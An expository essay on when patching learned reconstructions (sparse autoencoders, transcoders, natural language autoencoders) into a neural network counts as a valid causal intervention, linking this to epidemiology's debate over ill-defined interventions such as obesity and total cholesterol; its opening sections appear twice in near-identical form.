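# When patching a learned reconstruction into a neural network is a valid causal intervention

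## Activations, patches and learned reconstructions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by examining the network's internal parts. Their basic experiment is the patch, in which they run the network, overwrite one of the vectors it has computed partway through, let the run continue, and see what happens to the output. The new vector often comes from a second trained model, which approximates the network's internal vectors in a form that people can read and edit. The approximation is never exact. When the output changes after such a patch, the cause may be the researcher's edit, the error in the approximation, or the fact that the network is now in a state it never reaches by itself, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone.

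### Activations and patches

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. An activation, written h, is the vector the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up the residual stream there, a running state for that token to which each layer adds its contribution.

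Two kinds of component add to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

A patch overwrites an activation h with another vector h′ and lets every later computation proceed from the new value. This is written do(h ← h′), where "do" is a term from causal inference that marks an intervention as opposed to an observation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the usual way to measure a patch's effect. The experimenter chooses a number m that summarises the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, and records it in an ordinary run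 and again on the same input under do(h ← h′). The difference between the two values is the indirect effect of the patched activation.

In the simplest version, h′ comes from the same network running on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with Paris and Rome. A third run processes the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model outputs Paris, the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If it still outputs Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else.

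Other common choices of h′ are the average activation over many inputs, a vector of zeros, and the original activation with noise added. Mueller and colleagues warn that these are different operations and will identify different components as influential. A patch can also replace only part of the activation, such as a single neuron or a chosen subspace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to patch. One advantage of copying a whole activation from another run is that the network produced that vector on some input, which is not true of a vector produced by a trained approximation.

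### Three kinds of learned reconstruction

A learned reconstruction of an activation h, written R(h), is the output of a trained encoder and decoder. The encoder turns h into a description, and the decoder turns the description back into a vector. The three designs relevant here differ mostly in what the description consists of.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation h as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers use SAEs because features often match a recognisable concept, whereas single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The encoder computes a list of feature activations, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, so that R(h) = b_dec + Σ z_j d_j, where d_j is the direction of feature j. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection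 of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3, starts from the loss ‖h − R(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalises the size of the feature activations instead of their number. Its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had between about one million and 34 million features, and used fewer than 300 of them on an average token. Neither loss rewards directions that a person can understand, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out. A person or another model adds labels such as "Texas" afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active and naming what they share.

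A transcoder predicts an MLP's output y from its input x, using a small set of active features: ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse. The activation being reconstructed is the MLP's output, so y corresponds to h and ŷ to R(h). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Its loss sums the squared errors over all layers. Replacing the original network's MLPs with this transcoder gives a replacement model, whose computation is much easier to trace from feature to feature.

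A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation, in the slot where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer of interest, reads those paragraphs and produces a vector. Both train to minimise the average of ‖h − R(h)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Gibberish that carried the right information would do equally well on this loss. A first round of training on summaries, plus a penalty for drifting from the style learned there, keeps the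 text readable. Because the verbalizer samples its words at random, the same activation can yield different texts and therefore different reconstructions.

### Measuring what a reconstruction misses

The reconstruction error, e = h − R(h), is the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but take a two-dimensional example with h = (2, 1) and R(h) = (1.8, 0.6). The error is then e = (0.2, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2.

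The fraction of variance explained compares the average squared error of the reconstructions with the error from always returning the mean activation. Suppose the data hold a second activation, (0, 1), with reconstruction (0.4, 0.8). Its squared error is also 0.2. The mean of the two activations is (1, 1), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always returning the mean would score 0. Templeton and colleagues report at least 0.65 for their SAEs, and the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8.

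These scores describe only the vectors, not how the missing part affects the rest of the network. In the example, the two errors, (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2), are equally long. If later layers used only the first coordinate, the second error would change their input by twice as much as the first. McDougall and colleagues have the same reservation about their own variance measure, so they also splice the reconstruction into the running model and record how much worse its predictions become.

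Researchers often measure that downstream change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two output distributions, p from the ordinary run and q from the patched run. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives Austin a probability of 0.8 in the ordinary run and 0.6 after the patch, and we group all other answers together, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Austin is the top answer in both runs, so a researcher who checked only the top answer would see no change. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs with this divergence as an extra term in the loss, which encourages the SAEs to preserve the parts of the activation that affect the output, not only the large parts.

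### Three operations with one reconstruction

Researchers use the word "patching" for at least three different things they do with a reconstruction. R′(h) is the reconstruction after an edit, such as turning one feature down and another up, or changing a word in an NLA's text. In the table, the activation is still h = (2, 1), its reconstruction is (1.8, 0.6), and the edited reconstruction is (0.6, 1.8).

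| Operation | Patch | New vector in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the unedited reconstruction | do(h ← R(h)) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Inserting the edited reconstruction | do(h ← R′(h)) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| Making an error-preserving edit | do(h ← h + R′(h) − R(h)) | (0.8, 2.2) |

Inserting the unedited reconstruction tests the reconstruction itself, since any change in the output comes from losing the error e. Inserting the edited reconstruction both makes the edit and removes e. An error-preserving edit adds only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation, so it keeps whatever the encoder and decoder failed to capture. If the edit does nothing, the error-preserving version leaves the run unchanged, while inserting the reconstruction still disturbs it by removing e.

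Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, the error-preserving edit is simple. Changing feature j from z_j to z_j′ means adding (z_j′ − z_j)d_j to the activation. In a typical case, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the contributions of selected features from the original residual stream, without ever replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do something similar with text. They reconstruct one vector from the original description and another from an edited one, rescale the difference to a chosen strength, and add it to the original activation.

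An edit that keeps the error can still be unsafe. The network may never produce the vector (0.8, 2.2), and the old error may be incompatible with the new content.

### Texas, California and three claims

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to graph which features drove which others on this prompt, and finds features for Texas between "Dallas" and "say Austin".

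They then ran the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas, which turned up features for California in the corresponding spot. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. (Each of these was a group of related features, which the researchers had put together by hand before they measured any effects. For simplicity, call them the Texas feature and the California feature.)

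That answer can support three claims. An edited-network claim is about what the network outputs when this exact vector goes in, for example that Haiku outputs Sacramento with the California edit at this place on this prompt. The experiment establishes this directly, even if the vector is unnatural or "California" is a bad name for the feature. Someone who only wants to steer the model's answers may need nothing more. When Templeton and colleagues test a feature's "influence on behavior", they ask whether intervening on it produces relevant behaviour. Despite the word "influence", that is also a claim about an edited network.

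An influence claim is about the unpatched run. In this case, the claim is that the answer Austin depends on the Texas feature at this place. The swap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose Haiku got Austin entirely from a memorised link with Dallas, and the Texas feature was active but had no effect on the answer. Later layers could presumably still turn a strong California feature into Sacramento, because other prompts require that. The model would then answer Sacramento after the swap even though Texas had contributed nothing to Austin. Such a link is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues conclude that shortcut reasoning exists alongside the two-step route on this prompt.

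The researchers also suppressed features without substituting others, which tests influence more directly. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, while suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. But the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, and a transcoder feature of this type is never negative. So this test also compares the model with a state that does not occur naturally, and a milder edit might have had a different effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* makes the general point that a feature's effect is defined only relative to a specified edit, and that a feature which tracks a behaviour more closely need not have the larger effect on it.

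## Activations, patches and learned reconstructions

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by examining the network's internal parts. In its basic experiment, called a patch, a researcher runs the network, overwrites one of the vectors it has computed partway through, lets the run continue, and observes what happens to the output. The new vector often comes from a second trained model, which approximates the network's internal vectors in a form that people can read and edit. The approximation is never exact. When the output changes after such a patch, the researcher cannot tell from the output alone whether the cause is the edit, the error in the approximation, or the fact that the network is now in a state it never reaches by itself.

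### Activations and patches

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads "Colosseum" as four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position while the network processes an input. The activations at a single position, from the first layer to the last, make up the residual stream there, a running state to which each layer adds its contribution.

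Two kinds of component add to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

A patch replaces an activation h with another vector h′, and later computation proceeds from the new value. This is written do(h ← h′). The "do" comes from causal inference, where it distinguishes an intervention from an observation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the usual measurement. It uses a number m that summarises the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer over another. The difference between m in an ordinary run and m on the same input under do(h ← h′)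 is the indirect effect of the patched activation.

In the simplest version, h′ comes from the same network run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with Paris and Rome. They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs Paris, the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If it still outputs Rome, the relevant information was elsewhere.

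Other common choices of h′ are the average activation over many inputs, a vector of zeros, and the original activation with noise added. Mueller and colleagues warn that these are different operations and will identify different components as influential. A patch can also replace only part of the activation, such as a single neuron or a chosen subspace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to patch. Unlike a vector from a trained approximation, a whole activation copied from another run is guaranteed to be one the network produced on some input.

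### Three kinds of learned reconstruction

A learned reconstruction R(h) of an activation h is the output of a trained encoder and decoder. The encoder turns h into a description, and the decoder turns the description back into a vector. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders differ mostly in what the description consists of.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers use SAEs because features often match a recognisable concept, while single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The encoder computes a list of feature activations, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, so that R(h) = b_dec + Σ z_j d_j, where d_j is the direction of feature j. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues,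 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3, starts from the loss ‖h − R(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. The earlier *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalised the size of the feature activations instead of their number. Its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had between about one million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, neither loss rewards directions that a person can understand. A person or another model adds labels such as "Texas" afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active and naming what they share.

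A transcoder approximates a component of the network rather than reconstructing a vector from itself. It takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y, again through a small set of active features: ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse. The activation being reconstructed is the MLP's output, so y corresponds to h and ŷ to R(h). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The training loss sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty. Replacing the original network's MLPs with these transcoders gives a replacement model, whose internal steps are much easier to trace from feature to feature.

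A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer of interest, converts those paragraphs into a vector. Both are trained to minimise the average of ‖h − R(h)‖², the reconstructor by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. Gibberish that carried the right information would score just as well on this loss, so the text is kept readable by a first round of training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from the style learned there. Because the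 verbalizer samples its words at random, the same activation can yield different texts and therefore different reconstructions.

### Measuring what a reconstruction misses

The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, e = h − R(h). For example, in two dimensions, if h = (2, 1) and R(h) = (1.8, 0.6), then e = (0.2, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2.

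The fraction of variance explained compares the average squared error of the reconstructions with the error from always returning the mean activation. Suppose the data include a second activation, (0, 1), with reconstruction (0.4, 0.8). Its squared error is also 0.2. The mean of the two activations is (1, 1), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always returning the mean would score 0. Templeton and colleagues report at least 0.65 for their SAEs, and the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8.

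These scores compare vectors but don't measure how the missing part affects the rest of the network. In the example, the two errors, (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2), are equally long. If later layers used only the first coordinate, the second error would change their input twice as much as the first. McDougall and colleagues note the same limitation of their own variance measure. They also patch the reconstruction into the running model and record how much worse its predictions become.

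Researchers often measure that downstream change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distribution p from the ordinary run and the output distribution q from the patched run. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the model gives Austin a probability of 0.8 in the ordinary run and 0.6 after the patch, and all other answers are grouped together at 0.2 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Austin is the top answer in both runs, so a researcher who checked only the top answer would see no change. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs with this divergence as an extra term in the loss, which favours features that matter for the output over features that only help to reconstruct the vector.

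### Three operations with one reconstruction

The word "patching" covers at least three different things researchers do with a reconstruction. R′(h) denotes the reconstruction after an edit, such as turning one feature down and another up, or changing a word in an NLA's text. In the table, the activation is still h = (2, 1), its reconstruction is (1.8, 0.6), and the edited reconstruction is (0.6, 1.8).

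| Operation | Patch | New vector in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the unedited reconstruction | do(h ← R(h)) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Inserting the edited reconstruction | do(h ← R′(h)) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| Making an error-preserving edit | do(h ← h + R′(h) − R(h)) | (0.8, 2.2) |

Inserting the unedited reconstruction tests the reconstruction itself, since any change in the output comes from removing the reconstruction error e. Inserting the edited reconstruction both makes the edit and removes e. An error-preserving edit adds only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation, so it keeps e. If the edit does nothing, the error-preserving version leaves the run unchanged, while inserting the reconstruction still disturbs the run by removing e.

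The error-preserving edit is simple for an SAE because the reconstruction is a sum. Changing feature j from z_j to z_j′ means adding (z_j′ − z_j)d_j to the activation. In a typical case, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the contributions of selected features from the original residual stream, without substituting the SAE's reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do something similar with text. They reconstruct one vector from the original description and another from an edited one, rescale the difference to a chosen strength, and add it to the original activation.

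An edit that keeps the error can still be unsafe. The network may never produce the vector (0.8, 2.2), and the old error may not fit the new content.

### Texas, California and three claims

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that makes a good test case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, the researchers graphed which features drove which others on this prompt, and they found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "say Austin".

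The graph was only a hypothesis about Haiku, since it described the replacement model. More generally, a concept can be readable from a network's activations without playing any part in its processing, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stress. So the researchers intervened. They ran the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas, which turned up features for California in the corresponding spot. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. (Each of these was a group of related features, which the researchers had put together by hand before they measured any effects. For simplicity, call them the Texas feature and the California feature.)

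That answer can support three claims. The first is an edited-network claim, which is about what the network outputs when this exact vector is patched in. For example, Haiku outputs Sacramento when the California edit is made at this place on this prompt. The experiment establishes this directly, even if the vector is unnatural or "California" is a bad name for the feature. This may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model's answers. Templeton and colleagues test a feature's "influence on behavior" by checking whether intervening on it produces relevant behaviour. Despite the word "influence", what they test is also a claim about an edited network.

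An influence claim here means that in the ordinary run, with no patch, the answer Austin depends on the Texas feature at this place. The swap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose Haiku had got Austin entirely by a memorised link from Dallas, and the Texas feature was active but had no effect on the answer. Later layers could presumably still turn a strong California feature into Sacramento, because other prompts require it. The model would then answer Sacramento after the swap even though Texas had contributed nothing to Austin. This possibility is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues conclude that shortcut reasoning exists alongside the two-step route on this prompt.

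The researchers also suppressed features without replacing them, which tests influence more directly. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features changed little. But they suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, and a transcoder feature of this type is never negative on any input. The comparison is therefore still with a state that does not occur naturally, and a milder edit might have had a different effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point that a feature's effect is defined relative to a specified edit, and that a feature which tracks a behaviour more closely does not necessarily have a larger effect on it.

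A still stronger claim, about mechanism, is that Haiku computes such answers on ordinary inputs by using the Texas feature, finding the state first and then its capital. This claim covers both the route from the feature to the answer and prompts that nobody patched. Lindsey and colleagues aim to support claims of this kind, with reservations. They write that if the effects of an intervention match the graph, they gain confidence that the graph captures real though possibly incomplete mechanisms. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler circuit in the same place preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

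Part of the difficulty comes from the transcoder. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can make the replacement model reproduce the original's outputs exactly by adding the errors back and freezing the attention patterns, but they note that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld observe that in the Sacramento experiment, the features belong to the transcoder but the effect appears in the original model. This makes the test partly independent of the transcoder, because a badly wrong transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the test does not show that Haiku itself contains anything corresponding to the Texas feature.

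A separate doubt is whether the patch produces the answer through the network's natural mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, call an intervention "pernicious" for claims about the natural mechanism if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. The patched Dallas run ends in Sacramento, as Haiku's ordinary run on the Oakland prompt does, but it might use a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in that context. Strong edits make this a serious concern. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by as much as 15, and also argue that the harm depends on the claim. Here, a hidden pathway would invalidate the mechanism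 claim about Texas but not the claim about the edited network.

By itself, the answer Sacramento establishes only one of the three claims, the one about the edited network. Whether it also supports the other two depends largely on whether "replace Texas with California" specifies one operation or many, what else the patch changed besides the state, and whether the layers after the patch computed as they do in an ordinary run.

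## Ill-defined interventions, where one variable can be set in several ways

An intervention is ill-defined when researchers can carry it out in several ways that have different effects. To replace Texas with California in a network, for example, they have to decide which features count as the California feature, how far to turn them up, and how far to turn the Texas ones down. Different choices put different vectors into the network. The choice doesn't matter if every reasonable option changes the output in the same way, but otherwise "the effect of replacing Texas with California" is not a single quantity. Epidemiologists and statisticians have argued about such interventions for decades, mostly in connection with medical treatments and body weight.

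### Consistency and versions of treatment

Medical statisticians often define causal effects through potential outcomes. For a patient j and a treatment a, the potential outcome Y_j(a) is what would happen to the patient under a, whether or not the patient receives it. The effect of surgery on one patient is the difference between Y_j(surgery) and Y_j(no surgery), but researchers observe only one of the two. The consistency assumption, which connects potential outcomes to data, is that if patient j received treatment a, then the observed outcome Y_j equals Y_j(a).

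That looks like a truism, but VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, show how it can fail. Suppose that any of three surgeons might operate, and that the patient would survive with the first surgeon but not with the third. Then Y_j(surgery) has no single value. The statistician Donald Rubin excluded such cases by assuming that a treatment has no multiple versions that lead to different outcomes. (This is half of what Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. The other half is that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome.)

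Let Y_j(a, k) be the outcome when patient j receives version k of treatment a. The assumption is that Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′) for every patient, every treatment and every pair of versions. The versions may differ in any way that doesn't affect the outcome under study. For example, the choice of surgeon might affect the length of the scar but not survival.

When the assumption fails, researchers can treat each version as a separate treatment, such as "surgery by surgeon 2", or average over the versions in the proportions in which patients would receive them. The average is sometimes what a decision-maker wants. For example, a health service that compares surgery with radiation can't send every patient to its best surgeon, so it needs to know how patients fare with the surgeons it has. But the average depends on the mix of surgeons, so a hospital with a different mix may get a different result.

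In a patching experiment, the prompt corresponds to the patient and the feature's value to the treatment. The version of the treatment is the particular activation vector that gives the feature this value.

### The dispute over obesity

Obesity is a state rather than an action like surgery, and people can become obese or stop being obese in many ways. Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. The studies don't specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) they are comparing, and different ways of reaching the same BMI may lead to different mortality.

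Their argument starts with three imaginary randomised trials, which Jones (2024) summarises in *Paper 1*. One trial assigns people to exercise, another to a diet, and another to both, while the control groups carry on as usual. BMI and mortality are lower in every treated group, but the mortality results differ between trials. Each trial measures the effect of its own programme, not the effect of obesity. An observational study that compares people by BMI produces a single number, even though the researchers controlled nothing. To interpret that number, they must assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. Otherwise they must imagine a complicated and impracticable intervention that adjusts the causes of BMI to the proportions found among people who are not obese.

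Hernán went further in a 2016 article, *Does Water Kill?* The title's question can't be answered without more detail, because a swig of clean water is harmless but a swig from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could be fatal. Hernán recommends adding detail until the remaining vagueness no longer matters.

*Causality and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) objects that this standard would exclude too much. Obesity, high blood pressure and even carrying a cancer-related gene variant would no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists could study only interventions. *The Formal Approach to Quantitative Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2016), a reply defending the standard, says that it requires an intervention to be described specifically, even if nobody can perform it.

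VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On Well-Defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*, proposes roughly that setting X to x is well defined for an outcome Y if X having the value x, natural laws and everything else about the world together determine a single value of Y, or a single probability distribution over its values, for each individual in the population. A change to a single genetic variant meets this condition, because we can easily imagine that variant differing while everything else stays the same. A change in a town's temperature from 40 degrees to 30 is more doubtful, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to differ, and could do so in many ways. Human actions can also be ambiguous, since "take pill A" doesn't specify whether to take it in the morning or the evening.

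Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, thinks Hernán and Taubman have confused a cause with the tools for changing it. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?* (2018), he takes do(obesity = x) to mean a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. He counts the side effects of diets and exercise programmes as effects of dieting or exercising, not of obesity. A separate operator, do_a(X = x), can be defined for the effect of setting X by a particular method a. In Pearl's structural models, which express each variable as a function of its direct causes, consistency is a theorem, so it can't fail in the way Hernán and Taubman describe.

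Pearl gives the example of tyre pressure. A driver can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air, each of which could have its own side effects. Yet it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of the ride without saying how the pressure came about.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. VanderWeele thinks his definition roughly matches Pearl's operator, provided that X = x is specific enough to fix the outcome. Pearl concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that describing obesity properly would take a vector of many factors. His do(obesity = x) sets that whole vector, so he is defending an intervention on a fully described bodily state, while much of Hernán and Taubman's case concerns BMI, a single number that leaves most of that state unspecified.

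Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, distinguishes two reasons why trials of weight loss might disagree. One is that exercise affects mortality by a route other than weight. Such an intervention is called fat-handed, and it breaks one of the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention. The other is that the variable lumps together things with different effects, as total cholesterol does in the standard example, so that even an ideal intervention would give varying results. According to Dong, nothing in Hernán and Taubman's argument shows that obesity is a lumped variable, since that depends on how fat tissue causes disease. Pearl's reply is a good answer to the worry about side effects, but it doesn't help with lumped variables.

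### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and so recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol is made up of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of the diets give conflicting results.

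A made-up example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the total is LDL + HDL and risk = 2·LDL − HDL, in arbitrary units. Each row of the table shows one way to raise the total by 20.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| +10 | +10 | +20 | +10 |

If LDL rises by a and HDL by 20 − a, the risk changes by 2a − (20 − a) = 3a − 20. The instruction "raise the total by 20" doesn't specify a, so it doesn't determine whether the risk goes up or down. Better randomisation would not remove this ambiguity, which Dong notes is present even without confounding or random error.

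In Spirtes and Scheines's model, LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is. It is 0.484 across their whole imaginary population, so setting everyone's total to medium could make heart disease much more common or much rarer. They think an honest researcher could report both 0.8 and 0.1, put prior probabilities on the two ways of reaching medium, or answer "can't tell". Reporting just one of the numbers as the effect would be misleading, but a randomised trial does this. If the trial's drug works by raising HDL, the result is 0.1, and the data don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce 0.8.

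Observational data don't determine the effect either. Among people whose total is naturally medium, about 73% have high LDL and 61% have heart disease. The 61% depends on how common each version of a medium total is in this population, and a drug need not produce the same mixture.

Pearl's minimal intervention can pick out one version only after someone has chosen how to measure the size of a change, and nothing about heart disease determines that choice. If size is ordinary straight-line length, the smallest way to raise the total by 20 is to add 10 each to LDL and HDL, which raises the risk by 10. If size is instead a² + 4b², where a is the change in LDL and b the change in HDL, changes in HDL count for more. The smallest change then adds 16 to LDL and 4 to HDL, which raises the risk by 28. Pearl accepts that partly specified actions, such as "paint the wall red or blue", generally have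 a range of effects rather than a single effect. Raising total cholesterol seems to be such an action.

### The same arithmetic in a network

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂), a feature has the value f = h₁ + h₂, and the later layers compute the output 2h₁ − h₂. This is the cholesterol example with new names. Adding (20, 0) to the activation raises the feature by 20 and the output by 40. Adding (0, 20) also raises the feature by 20 but lowers the output by 20, and adding (10, 10) raises the feature by 20 and the output by 10.

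A researcher who changes f and holds everything else fixed still has to choose what "everything else" is, because that depends on how the activation is described. The activation is a two-dimensional vector, so describing it takes one variable besides f, and h₁, h₂ and h₁ − h₂ are all legitimate options. The same change in f raises the output by 40 if h₂ stays fixed, lowers it by 20 if h₁ stays fixed, and raises it by 10 if h₁ − h₂ stays fixed.

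With an SAE, the researcher doesn't see this choice, because the decoder has already fixed it. Each feature has one direction d, and turning the feature up by 20 adds 20d to the activation. If d = (1, 0), the researcher measures an increase of 40, and if d = (0.5, 0.5), an increase of 10. Both directions raise h₁ + h₂ by 20, so the researcher can't tell them apart from the feature's value.

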